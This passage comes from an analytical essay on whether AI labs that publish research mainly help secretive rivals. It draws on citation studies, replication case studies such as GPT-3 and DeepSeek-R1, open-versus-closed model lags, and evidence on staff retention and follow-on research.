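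A second explanation is home bias, the tendency to cite researchers from one's own country more than its share of the world's papers would predict. If Chinese researchers mostly cite each other, their dependence on American work may be smaller than it looks. Two recent studies disagree about how strong this bias is in China. *Paper tiger?* (Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay, 2025) found that Chinese papers in leading journals received 57.2% of their citations from China, which was 42.3 percentage points more than China's share of the world's papers. The American gap was 15.9 points, and China's was growing. *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact* (Deng, Ma and Liu, 2026) compared actual citations with a randomly shuffled citation network and found that China's home bias was no stronger than that of other large producers and had been shrinking for years.

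A lot of this disagreement may be arithmetic. Qiu and colleagues subtract the expected share of home citations from the actual share, while Deng and colleagues divide the actual share by the expected one. Suppose a domestic paper is always ten times as likely as a foreign one to cite a country's research, and the country grows from 5% of the world's papers to 25%:

| Measure | At 5% of world papers | At 25% of world papers |
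|---|---|---|
| Home share of citations received | 34% | 77% |
| Actual minus expected share | 29 points | 52 points |
| Actual divided by expected share | 6.9 | 3.1 |
| Foreign reliance, by the patent formula | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Home bias rises sharply by one measure and falls by more than half by the other, even though nobody's behaviour has changed. China grew rapidly in this period, so neither trend is good evidence that Chinese researchers became more or less inward-looking. The choice of measure also affects how countries rank. With Qiu and colleagues' figures, the division measure would put India at about 7.4 and China at about 3.8, but the subtraction measure makes China the clear outlier. Deng and colleagues add that citing domestic work can be reasonable when a country leads a field.

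Language explains little of China's unusually large home bias. The bias hardly changed when Qiu and colleagues allowed for linguistic and geographic distance between countries, and their sample contained only English-language journals. NeurIPS papers are also in English. Language may matter more for patents, since few American inventors can read Chinese patents in the original. But this barrier should discourage citations to Chinese patents in every field, so it doesn't readily explain why Americans are more reluctant to cite them in AI than in other fields.

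The remaining possibility is that American researchers miss Chinese work that would be useful to them. This is also consistent with a high home share for China, which can result from foreigners citing Chinese papers too little. The best evidence is from chemistry, where China has long been strong. Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2022), in *Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?*, followed 751 leading chemists outside the United States, 156 of them in China. Among articles of similar quality, the Chinese ones received 28% fewer citations from American researchers than the others.

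The penalty was about half as large for Chinese chemists who had trained in the United States. Researchers with Chinese names who worked outside China did not face it, so ethnic prejudice is an unlikely cause. A similar penalty appeared in the scientific references of American patents. It seems that American chemists often learn of foreign work through people they know, and that many good Chinese papers don't reach them that way.

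Nobody has shown that the same is true of AI, and I would not assume that the figure of 28% carries over.

But if something similar happens there, part of the American disadvantage comes from not reading what China publishes, and withholding American papers wouldn't fix that. The Chinese authors in all these datasets have also, by definition, disclosed their work. A one-way flow requires the reader to disclose little in return, so a citation imbalance between two countries that both publish is weaker evidence of one than it first seems.

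### Big Tech, and labs that leave no citations

Citations only weakly support the idea that large technology companies mainly cite one another's research. Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, sorted 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences by acknowledged funding. Industry-funded papers cited other industry-funded papers only about 2 percentage points more than the average paper did. The margin was larger for papers with public or non-profit funding, and for papers with no funding, when they cited papers in their own category.

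The companies also supplied a lot of useful research. Between 2018 and 2022, the median industry-funded paper received 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with no funding. However, industry's share of the conference papers fell from 11% in 2020 to 9% in 2022. Gnewuch and colleagues suspect that companies were moving to preprints and their own websites, and note that authors sometimes forget or omit to acknowledge funding.

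Unpublished research is a much bigger gap in citation data. A lab that publishes nothing leaves no citations, however much it borrows. Outsiders know that OpenAI used the Transformer in 2018 because OpenAI said so. If OpenAI had kept GPT secret, it would still have used Google's research, but citation data would not have shown it.

Suppose two labs each draw on 100 outside papers a year, but one writes up all its work and the other only a twentieth. The first might cite 100 of those papers and the second 5. Adjusting for how much each lab publishes doesn't solve this, because the few projects a secretive lab publishes may differ from the rest. A lab that publishes its safety research and holds back its capabilities work, as Anthropic said it did in 2024, would appear from its citations to borrow mostly from safety researchers.

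Patents reveal some borrowing by companies that publish few papers, which is a strength of the study by Arora and colleagues. But a company can keep a method as a trade secret instead. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek are all missing from the lists of the ten largest patent holders that Fang and colleagues give for each branch of AI. (These labs are young and the lists count patents from many years, so they might be missing even if they patented eagerly.)

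A secretive lab's citations show only the minimum amount of outside research it uses, so having few of them is not evidence of independence. Growing secrecy can even look like growing self-reliance, since American labs' recorded citations to Chinese research could fall if they used more of it while publishing less of their own. The datasets on AI papers and patents end between 2021 and 2023, too early to capture most of the recent shift away from publishing or the spread of Chinese open-weight models.

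## From a published paper to a working copy

To compete with a paper's publisher, a reader has to do more than cite the paper. It has to build a working system from it, which takes roughly five steps:

1. Learning that the result is possible. This takes no technical detail, and it tells managers that money spent on the same idea probably won't be wasted.
2. Recovering the method, meaning the design of the model and the way its developers trained it.
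3. Supplying what the paper leaves out. After DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 in 2024 without its code, for example, outside teams had to write their own.
4. Finding the computing power and data.
5. Testing the copy against the original, which is hard if outsiders can't run the original.

Different levels of disclosure shorten different steps. An announcement gives away only the first step. Even with the weights, anyone who wants to build a better model still has to do steps two to four.

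### Why a secretive lab needs research of its own

Cohen and Levinthal (1990) argued in *Absorptive Capacity* that a firm's ability to use outside research depends largely on what it already knows. Part of their argument comes from psychology. People learn by linking new material to things already in memory, so students who knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP, another language, much more effectively than beginners did. The employee who reads a paper also has to pass the knowledge on to colleagues who can use it, and they need enough shared background to understand each other.

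Their model of a firm's technical knowledge is roughly:

new knowledge = own research + absorptive capacity × (rivals' spillovers + knowledge from universities, government and other outside sources)

A firm's own research produces new findings and also raises its absorptive capacity, which is its ability to understand and use outside knowledge. The second effect is largest in fields where knowledge is complex, advances quickly, builds on earlier findings or exists mainly as unwritten practice. Frontier AI fits all four descriptions fairly well.

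The earlier two-lab example assumed that the share *a* that the secretive lab absorbs is fixed. Suppose instead that the secretive lab halves its own research from 4 advances a year to 2, and *a* falls from 0.7 to 0.5 as its staff lose touch with the field. Its yearly gain drops from 12 advances to 8, so giving up 2 of its own advances reduces its total by 4. This weakens the idea, drawn from Amir and Wooders' model, that free knowledge would lead a secretive lab to cut its research.

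Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, concluded that spillovers can increase the total amount of research in an industry. They tested their model on 1,719 business units of American manufacturers, combining research spending from 1975 to 1977 with a survey of laboratory managers. Spillovers discouraged research less in industries that relied more on basic science, where Cohen and Levinthal expected learning to be harder. In chemicals and electrical equipment, research spending was higher where more knowledge leaked out, though this result was not quite significant under one of the statistical methods. The evidence is indirect, because the study never observed firms learning and inferred how hard learning was from the kind of science an industry used.

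Cohen and Levinthal thought that hiring the people a firm needs would only partly work, because new staff take time to become useful and much of what they need to know is tacit knowledge about how that firm works. They also described "lockout", in which a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field loses the ability to judge new developments and may never get back in. But a firm that keeps up basic research can be a "fast second" when a competitor makes a major advance.

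A lab that does no research and relies on other people's papers is not a realistic threat at the frontier, but the secretive labs that worry publishing labs already do plenty of research.

### Four attempts at a copy

The developers of the copies below had different amounts of disclosed material to work from. The figures for the two copies of GPT-3 come mostly from Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies by Ben Cottier. The developers of the other copies reported their own results.

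| Copy | What the copier had | Time after the original | Compute cost | Team | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B, by EleutherAI, after GPT-3 | Method; API access | 20 months | Donated | Two people did most of the work | Clearly weaker |
| OPT-175B, by Meta, after GPT-3 | Method; API access | 23 months | About $6 million | 11 people | Roughly level, but disputed |
| DeepSeek-R1, after OpenAI's o1 | Existence of the result, with a hint at the method; API access | 4 months | $0.3 million, plus about $5.6 million for the base model | 18 core contributors | Level in mathematics, behind on science questions |
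| DAPO, by ByteDance and Tsinghua University, after R1 | Method; weights | 2 months | No figure published | Joint company and university team | Matched R1's training method on a smaller model, but not R1 itself |

The costs are not strictly comparable because Meta's figure includes an allowance for failed runs and preliminary experiments, while DeepSeek's covers only the main training runs.

The slowest copiers had a full description of the method, while DeepSeek had little more than a hint and took four months. The amount disclosed matters less than one might expect when the readers and the computing costs differ this much.

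### GPT-3 and its successors

In May 2020, OpenAI published a paper describing GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. The paper gave the model's architecture and hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that developers choose before training. OpenAI did not release the training code or weights, and sold access to the model through an API.

DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips. Cottier concluded that they lacked the insight that such models were useful and would predictably improve with size. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on Gopher, told him that DeepMind had begun scaling up its language models before GPT-3 appeared, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the biggest accelerator across his cases, ahead of sponsored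 computing power and open-source training tools. This suggests that the strongest readers gained a lot from the first of the five steps. Demonstrating the model could have given away that insight even if OpenAI had hidden the whole method.

DeepMind also didn't describe Gopher publicly until December 2021, a year after training it. Cottier estimates that nine months of the delay was avoidable, and apparently happened partly because DeepMind wanted to slow wide access to a powerful model. During that year, an outsider counting published models would have thought DeepMind was still catching up. Release dates can therefore greatly overstate how long a capable but secretive developer needs to reproduce a published model.

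Weaker developers had different problems in reproducing published models. Cottier identifies the cost of computing power as the main obstacle, followed by scarce expertise. In an average project, computing cost about 16 times as much as salaries (with a 90% interval of 3 to 81). He was 85% confident that in the two years after GPT-3's publication, every publicly known model like it came from a company that did machine-learning research and had more than $10 million in capital, or from a partnership with such a company.

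Money could replace some expertise. Cottier thought that on a total computing budget of about $2 million, only the top three to seven labs could have replicated GPT-3, because only they had cheap access to chips and could succeed with few failed runs. With $10 million, four people with two years of combined experience might have managed it. The $8 million difference is a very rough estimate of what the top labs' tacit knowledge and hardware advantages were worth in 2022. A large company or a state could easily afford that, but it would be a serious barrier for a university group.

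How much would OpenAI have sped up its copiers by disclosing more? Cottier's guesses, all with wide margins, are:

- Publishing the hyperparameters, which OpenAI did, saved about 8% of the computing needed for a replication. It probably saved EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective, about two weeks.
- Publishing the training code would have saved EleutherAI two months and Meta two weeks.
- Publishing the dataset and the code for processing it would have saved EleutherAI about four weeks.

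Having the code would have saved EleutherAI and Meta a similar share of their projects, somewhere around 15%. It looks much more valuable to EleutherAI, the weaker team, because its mostly part-time project lasted more than a year, while Meta's lasted 11 weeks. The code would not have brought either team much closer to affording the chips.

Meta's final training run cost about $1.7 million, against $12 million for OpenAI's. Newer chips, rather than savings from reading the paper, explain most of this sevenfold fall. Meta's chips had about 2.5 times the peak speed of OpenAI's at a similar rental price. Cottier later pointed out that Meta also reported using 47% of its chips' theoretical speed, compared with 21% for GPT-3. Together, the faster chips and higher utilisation account for a factor of 5.6. Some of the higher utilisation probably came from published work, but from tools such as NVIDIA's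 Megatron-LM rather than from OpenAI.

A developer working from a published paper should save most by avoiding failed attempts. This saving matters most to the dispute, but the case studies don't measure it. Cottier puts the total computing cost, including failures and preliminary experiments, at $49 million for GPT-3 and $6 million for OPT-175B. But he got these totals by assuming that inventor and copier each spent about three times the cost of their final run.

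It is also unclear whether Meta succeeded. Cottier originally counted a replication as successful if its performance came within 2% of the original's on the same tests. He later commented that he would probably no longer class OPT-175B as a success. The comparison was itself difficult, because Meta's team could not reproduce GPT-3's reported result on one reading test, even through OpenAI's own API. If OPT-175B does not count as a success, an open replication took longer than 23 months.

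### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1, and from R1 to its copies

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI said it had trained the model with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and training makes the rewarded behavior more likely. It also said results improved with more training and with more time spent reasoning. It did not publish the details of its training method, and it hid the raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

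The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days later, with downloadable weights and a paper on the method. R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, against 79.2% for the full version of o1. It scored 71.5% on a test of graduate-level science questions, against 75.7% for o1.

The core of the method is simple enough to state here. The model writes a group of answers to a problem whose solution a program can check. Each answer gets a reward, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and then a relative score:

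score = (reward − group's average reward) ÷ group's standard deviation

If 4 answers out of 16 are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the positively scored answers more likely. This method raised the AIME score of DeepSeek's base model from 15.6% to 71.0% without worked examples of reasoning. For R1 itself, DeepSeek added further stages, including some training on selected examples. The paper also described two approaches that had failed, which can save competitors money.

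DeepSeek learned from OpenAI that the result was possible and roughly how OpenAI had achieved it. OpenAI has also accused it of distillation. But DeepSeek had published the scoring method above in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared, so it had already made considerable progress on a similar approach. It had also just trained a strong base model, which is why the reasoning stage could cost only about $294,000. A lab without such a model would first have had to spend millions of dollars on one.

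Others then copied R1 in turn. Within days, a Berkeley group reported that its TinyZero project had reproduced the same training effect for less than $30, in a small model that solved number puzzles. Hugging Face began rebuilding the training code and data that DeepSeek had withheld.

The DAPO project shows how much the missing details mattered. When its researchers applied the published method to an existing model with 32 billion parameters, it scored 30% on the AIME, compared with the 47% DeepSeek had reported from training the same model. About eight weeks after R1's release, the DAPO team had made several changes and reached 50% with half as many training steps as DeepSeek.

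One of those changes follows from the scoring formula. When every answer in a group is right, or every answer is wrong, each reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. As the model improves, more problems become useless in this way. The team filtered them out, which raised the score from 42% to 50%. The team also changed how it handled answers that hit the length limit, because penalising them had punished sound reasoning along with bad. Neither idea is very deep, but a team needs absorptive capacity to notice such problems and run the experiments.

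A large gap remained between R1, which scored 79.8%, and DAPO's much smaller model, which scored 50%. The DAPO team published its fixes, code and data, but a secretive lab in its place could have kept them to itself.

### How often published results can be reproduced

These famous cases may not be typical. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) examined 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. The researchers used a language model to check whether each paper reported seven things that help outsiders repeat an experiment, such as open code, open data and the hardware used. The share of empirical papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64%.

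From this they estimate that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28% to 64%. They did not rerun the experiments. Instead, they took success rates from an earlier study, 86% for papers with code and data and 33% for papers with data alone, and applied them to each year's mix. For 2024 the sum is:

64% × 0.86 + 27% × 0.33 ≈ 64%

Papers that used private data add nothing to the total because there was no success rate to apply to them. The 86% comes from six successes in seven attempts, and the 33% from five in fifteen. With so few attempts, the true rate for papers with code and data could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to nearly 100%. The language model also checked only whether a paper mentioned a link to code, and code often fails to run. In an older study that Coakley and colleagues cite, researchers could run the code for only 48.3% of 601 computer science papers.

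The rise in sharing is real, though, and it has made ordinary published results easier to absorb. It is consistent with frontier labs publishing less. The share of conference papers with an industry author has fallen since a peak between 2018 and 2021, while the industry papers that remain have become better documented. Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies may now publish mainly what no longer gives them an edge. If so, a developer that doesn't publish can use a larger share of each paper, but the papers are less valuable. And "reproducible" here means reaching the same conclusion from the same data, which is much less than building a product that competes with a frontier lab's.

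### The lag between closed and open-weight models

The lag between closed and open-weight models is the most watched measure of how quickly AI capabilities spread. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it by counting back to the day a publicly available closed model first reached the open-weight model's score on an index of many tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out.

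Other measures give longer lags:

- Epoch AI put the average at four months from January to May 2026, and noted in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.
- On computer-security skills, the lag was six to seven months according to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Epoch AI published in October 2026. In August the UK AI Security Institute had found four to seven months, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).
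- *How far behind are open models* compared results on 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance.

The last result suggests that some open-weight developers tune their models to the public tests, or at least that public scores overstate their models' ability. I would treat "three to six months" as a decent summary of the lag in general ability and assume the lag is somewhat longer for skills that are harder to measure.

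None of this measures how fast labs learn from papers. The leading closed labs now publish little about their methods, so labs catching up with them must rely largely on their own research, other open labs' papers, distillation, hired staff or more chips. Published knowledge mostly flows from open labs to closed ones. A closed lab can read an open lab's paper on the day it appears, and if it uses the ideas well, the frontier moves forward and the open lab's lag grows. A long lag could therefore be a sign that closed labs are learning a lot from open ones.

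Timing also distorts the figures. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, only because 29 days had passed. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If closed labs wait longer than open labs to release their models, the true lag is longer than the measured one.

Even an exact figure for the lag would leave the rate of copying unknown. In Gan's model, described earlier, a follower's steady lag behind the leader depends on both its own research and its copying, so different rates of copying can produce the same lag. If the lag is four months and the follower's own research runs at 40% of the leader's speed, it must be closing 15% of the gap each month by copying. If its own research runs at 80%, it needs to close only 5%.

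The lag also applies to finished models, not to knowledge of how to build the next one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included its full data recipe.

### What a rival would have found anyway

Readers gain from a publication only the knowledge they would otherwise have lacked. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, call this the question of counterfactual possession. They were writing about whether published AI research helps people misuse it, but the same reasoning applies to competitors. A reader benefits if it is capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it alone. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone".

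Different parts of a release help different developers. A deep insight helps strong labs that had narrowly missed it. Code helps weaker teams more, because strong ones can write their own from the paper. Weights help those who can't afford the training run. A lab worried about a particular competitor should therefore ask which of these the competitor lacks. If the competitor is rich and experienced, publishing the insight but withholding the code probably protects very little.

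A published paper saves a reader the difference between the time needed to find the result alone and the time needed to copy it. For GPT-3, Cottier guessed that without the relevant papers, another developer would have discovered either a comparable model or the scaling laws behind it in about six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. DeepMind took seven months to build Gopher with the papers in hand. The two figures may cover different milestones, since finding the scaling laws comes before training a large model. Still, the strongest rival may have gained only months from the publication. Slower developers such as Meta could have gained more, because the six-month estimate is for whichever developer would have got there first.

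Developers sometimes argue that publishing does no harm because someone else would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this as a reason for a single lab to publish, and say that researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. The argument is still sound for a lab that considers only its competitive position.

Labs can usually only guess how close their rivals are, but a case from October 2026 provides dates. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a basic problem in logic, takes exponential time to solve, meaning that any algorithm needs at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case for n variables and some fixed δ above zero. OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation on 26 October. Anthropic then posted its own, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and said that an internal model had found the core algorithm on 16 October without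 human input.

If that date is right, OpenAI's publication gave Anthropic nothing essential, because Anthropic had already had the main idea for ten days. Keeping the proof secret would have given OpenAI almost no lead over Anthropic on this result. Other researchers gained far more from the publication. The problem had been open for decades, and some of them posted simpler proofs within days of the release, so they could plainly absorb the idea and had only lacked access to it.

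Anthropic supplied its own date and had a reason to show that it had not come second. The two dates don't show who was first, because OpenAI's is a release date and its model must have found the proof earlier. The example may also make independent discovery look more common than it is, because a lab has something to announce only if it came close to being first. Both companies had very capable models to apply to the same well-known question, but a rival is less likely to find an unexpected training method on its own, because it would not know there was anything to look for.

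## What comes back to a lab that publishes

A publishing lab may get outside research that builds on its work, independent checks of its results, staff who want to publish, and users for its tools. In the two-lab model, b was the value of follow-on research and c was the share of it that a secretive rival could also use. Anyone can read a follow-up paper or a public bug report, so c is probably close to 1 for research and checking. It is much lower for staff and users, because a researcher who joins the publisher isn't working for the rival. If the rival can use none of the returns, publishing at a = 0.7 improves the publisher's relative position once the returns exceed 7 advances a year, half the earlier figure.

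### Follow-on research

The most detailed evidence comes from *Bread Upon the Waters* (Shvadron, 2025), a study of scientific papers by American public companies. In their patents, companies directly cited only 7% of the papers they had published from 1980 to 2000. For another 33%, they cited outside research that had cited the company's paper, either directly or through one or two intermediate papers.

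The 33% figure is generous, because nearly 14 points come from the third generation, where the connection to the original paper can be very loose, and only 7 come from the first. In Shvadron's main sample, the median paper had about 2,000 descendants, so a company that patents heavily may well cite one of its own paper's descendants without having gained anything from publishing. Direct and first-generation citations together cover about 14% of papers.

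IBM's work on superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, shows how large the indirect return can look. In 1986 two IBM researchers, Bednorz and Müller, found a superconductor that worked at unusually high temperatures. Sixteen IBM patents cited their paper, and Shvadron puts the value of those patents to IBM at $146 million. Outsiders wrote 6,166 papers that cited it, and these led to roughly 64,000 second-generation and 381,000 third-generation citations. Another 563 IBM patents, worth $1.9 billion, cited this later research. But that figure is the full value of those patents, and outside research on superconductors contributed only an unknown part of it.

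These counts can't separate the effect of follow-on research from that of the original paper's quality, since a promising result attracts both outsiders and more company money. Shvadron therefore looked for differences in attention that were unrelated to quality. Journals usually fill issues in the order they accept papers. Before researchers read journals online, someone who picked up an issue for a famous author's paper might notice the paper printed next to it. Shvadron measured fame by the H-index, the largest number h for which an author has h papers with at least h citations each, and added up the two highest values among the other authors in the issue. Among papers from the same journal and year, doubling this sum raised follow-on research by about 7%.

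The main analysis uses this variation for 164,516 observations from 1,522 companies between 1990 and 2012. A doubling of follow-on research had these estimated effects:

| Outcome for the company | Average | After a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| The paper's company authors publish again | 50% | 59% |
| They file a patent at least five years later | 30% | 37% |
| They are still publishing there ten years later | 25% | 33% |

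The last row is Shvadron's measure of retention. It counts someone who stays but stops publishing as having left.

The direction of these effects is more reliable than their size. Without the journal-issue method, a doubling of follow-on research is associated with a rise of only about half a percentage point each in later publication and retention. The method makes both estimates about fifteen times larger. Shvadron suggests this is because readers who find a paper by chance often come from distant fields and see new uses for it. That is plausible, but if so, the estimates apply to an unusual kind of follow-on research.

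The study also compares published papers with other published papers, so it can't show what a company would have gained by keeping a result secret. Shvadron warns that the benefits may not fully offset what rivals learn. Companies whose follow-on research appeared in more patents by outsiders later published and patented less, other things equal. This is only a correlation, but it fits Arora and colleagues' finding that use by rivals discourages corporate research.

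A lab that publishes sometimes gets little or nothing back. In 2004 researchers at Bell Labs published a way to control how liquids spread on very finely structured surfaces. More than 2,400 patents drew on the research that followed, and none belonged to Bell Labs or its parent company. Much of that research concerned miniature laboratory devices, whereas the Bell Labs team was interested in batteries. Lockheed Martin also got little back from a 2005 paper on a specialised antenna, but in that case little research followed. Only 16 outside papers cited it, possibly because few academics worked on such antennas.

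### Whether this carries over to AI

Frontier AI could resemble the case of Lockheed's antennas, because many academics who want to build on a paper can't afford the computing power. Most outsiders who can work at full scale are other large developers, who may keep their improvements to themselves. If they do, the publisher gets little follow-on research from the readers who learn most from its papers.

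But much useful AI research doesn't need full scale. The Berkeley reproduction of DeepSeek-R1's training effect, for example, needed only a small model. Open weights also spare outsiders the cost of training, so a lab that releases them may get more academic follow-on research than one that publishes only a method. Shvadron found larger benefits in little-explored fields and where the company held related patents. The first condition should favour AI. AI labs rely less on patents, though control of chips and customers might serve a similar purpose.

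Timing is another difference. In Shvadron's data, a company's patents cited its own papers after 3.5 years on average, first-generation follow-on research after 8.2 years, and third-generation research after 13.4 years. A return that takes eight years is nearly useless to a lab whose competitors are a few months behind. AI moves faster than this. DeepSeek had the DAPO team's fixes to R1's method within weeks, but its competitors got them on the same day.

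There is little direct evidence on AI. Shvadron cites a 2023 study by Jee and Sohn, which found that AI companies' publications contributed to outside research and that the companies' own patenting later benefited. However, the evidence was correlational.

### Outside checking

Outsiders can also tell a lab whether its research is any good. This helps managers, who have to decide which projects to fund but often can't judge specialised work themselves. Shvadron quotes a former Google Brain employee who said Google for some time tied researchers' promotions to outside recognition of their work.

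To test for this benefit, Shvadron separated later patents that cited the follow-on research from those that did not. Both kinds became more likely when follow-on research increased. If a company patents more without citing the outside work, it may have gained confidence in its own project rather than a new technical idea. The test is indirect, because inventors can learn from a paper without citing it. Shvadron also found some evidence that outside validation mattered more for less prominent authors, which would make sense if managers were less sure about them.

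A rival that doesn't publish can still read what outsiders find when they check published work. If they confirm that a method works, the rival no longer has to spend money finding out, and if they find a flaw, the rival can avoid it too. Outside checking therefore makes the publisher's research more reliable but does little to improve its position against a rival that reads carefully. The publisher's staff already know the project, though, so they can probably act on a correction sooner.

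### Pay and the freedom to publish

Many scientists want to publish, both to advance their careers and because they value contributing to science. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 2004) tested whether they accept lower pay for jobs that let them publish. This is hard to measure because the best scientists tend to get both higher salaries and more freedom. Suppose one biologist could earn $100,000 in a job that allows publishing or $110,000 in one that doesn't, while a less able colleague could earn $70,000 or $80,000 in the same two kinds of job. If the first takes the job with publishing and the second takes the one without, publishing appears to raise pay by $20,000, even though it would lower each biologist's pay by $10,000.

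Stern studied postdoctoral biologists who each had several job offers. Among offers to the same person, jobs with more freedom to do science paid less. The result disappeared without that comparison, so it depends heavily on the method.

A ban on publishing therefore works like a pay cut for an AI lab's researchers. The lab may have to raise salaries to make up for it, which a rich lab can do. Stern's estimate of the discount also comes from biologists choosing among ordinary jobs, and the discount may be small compared with what AI companies now pay.

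Publishing could also make staff easier to poach, because it shows rivals which researchers are good. Shvadron's retention result suggests that, on average, the benefits outweighed this risk. A doubling of follow-on research also raised a company's chance of later recruiting a renowned scientist in a related area from 8% to about 12%.

### Departures from Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind tightened its publication rules and then lost many well-known researchers, so it looks like a natural test. Zeki Data, a British company, tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. In figures it gave Nolan in August 2026, DeepMind's hires per departure fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, pointed out that the fall coincided with the tighter rules, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may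 have made DeepMind less appealing.

The ratio of hires to departures is a poor measure of discontent because it depends on how fast a lab is growing. If 10% of staff left every lab each year, DeepMind's average growth of 27% a year would produce 3.7 hires per departure, while Anthropic's 152% would produce about 16. DeepMind's ratio could have fallen simply because the lab slowed its hiring. Its starting ratio may also have been inflated by arrivals from Google Brain, which Google merged into DeepMind in April 2023.

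The publication explanation also fits poorly with where people went. Of those who left in the year before August 2026, 25% joined Anthropic and 14% joined OpenAI. Neither company publishes much about how it builds its best models, so researchers who cared mainly about publishing would have had little reason to choose them. Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the Transformer paper, left for OpenAI in June, as Axios reported in *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). Google had earlier paid more than $2 billion in a deal to bring in Shazeer and part of his start-up's team.

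Current and former staff gave Nolan several other reasons for the departures:

- Meta and Microsoft were offering a lot of cash.
- OpenAI and Anthropic could offer shares ahead of a stock-market listing.
- Morale was low, and staff were frustrated about Google's position in the AI race.

Some researchers also disliked the shift from open-ended science to improving Gemini. This shift is hard to separate from the publication rules because both came from the same commercial pressure. When Jeff Dean left in August to found a start-up, he said it might make decisions "not necessarily in the company's purist financial interests", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). That expresses a wish to choose research freely, which is related to wanting to publish but not the same.

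Other staff objected to Google's April 2026 agreement to let the Pentagon use its technology. The deal came up often in exit interviews, according to sources quoted in Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale*. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former researcher writes that they left because of the company's military contracts. Google told Axios that a smaller share of its AI staff had left in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and that over 90% of people offered AI jobs accepted. Google has an interest in saying so, but if it is right, the ratio fell more because hiring slowed than because departures rose.

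A better test would compare teams that the embargo affected with teams that it didn't. Zeki's data allow a crude version. Specialists in language models and systems that combine text with images or sound made up 19.2% of leavers but only 15.6% of joiners, while DeepMind gained in robotics and machine learning for science. The embargo on generative AI papers could explain this pattern if it drove people out, but so could higher pay elsewhere, since rivals bid most for those specialists. Zeki calls this a net loss, but at two hires per departure the lab would have gained about 31 such specialists for every 19 it lost.

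The publication rules probably mattered to some of the people who left. The data don't show how many, or whether any would have stayed under the old rules at the same pay.

### Adoption of a publisher's models

An open lab can also benefit when other developers build on its models. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) of the University of Florida estimated this benefit using 95 open-weight models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and OpenAI between July 2023 and October 2025. They scored each model's openness on six criteria, including its licence and the disclosure of its training data, and counted how many developers on Hugging Face built on it.

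In their model, a lab opens up until the cost of a little more openness equals what it brings in:

marginal cost = short-run benefit + later benefit

The costs of publishing include making imitation easier. In the short run, the lab benefits by selling related services, such as hosting, to new users. Later, it learns from those users' training recipes, data and bug reports, and makes a better model that attracts more users. Jamison and Yu found that the short-run benefits covered less than half of the immediate costs, and that these later spillovers covered the rest.

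They also estimated that having 100 more developers build on a model was associated with a rise of 0.05 in the quality of its successor, on a scale from 0 to 1 where the average was about 0.25. By their equation, a lab would have to make the successor more than four times as large to get the same improvement from size alone. That estimate seems high. It uses only 62 pairs of successive models, and labs that attract many developers may be improving quickly for other reasons.

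The headline result needs even more caution. Jamison and Yu had no records of what openness cost the labs, so they chose the cost figures that best explained the labs' observed choices, assuming that each new user was worth 2.5 units in the short run. They then estimated that value at 0.03. They report that repeating the procedure until the two figures agreed was numerically unstable. They also assume that labs choose the level of openness that benefits them most. If Meta had overestimated the value of openness, the calculation would still have shown a large later benefit.

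The study is better evidence of what open labs seem to expect than of what they receive. Because it leaves out closed labs, it can't show how much those labs learn from the same public recipes and data.

More openness increased adoption for most models, but the effect shrank as quality rose, which is relevant to frontier models. It turned negative at a quality score of about 0.43, and the best model in the sample scored 0.58. Jamison and Yu suggest that many developers lack the computing power to run the strongest models themselves, so they gain little from having the weights. Jamison and Yu did not test this explanation directly.

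### What secrecy costs its owner

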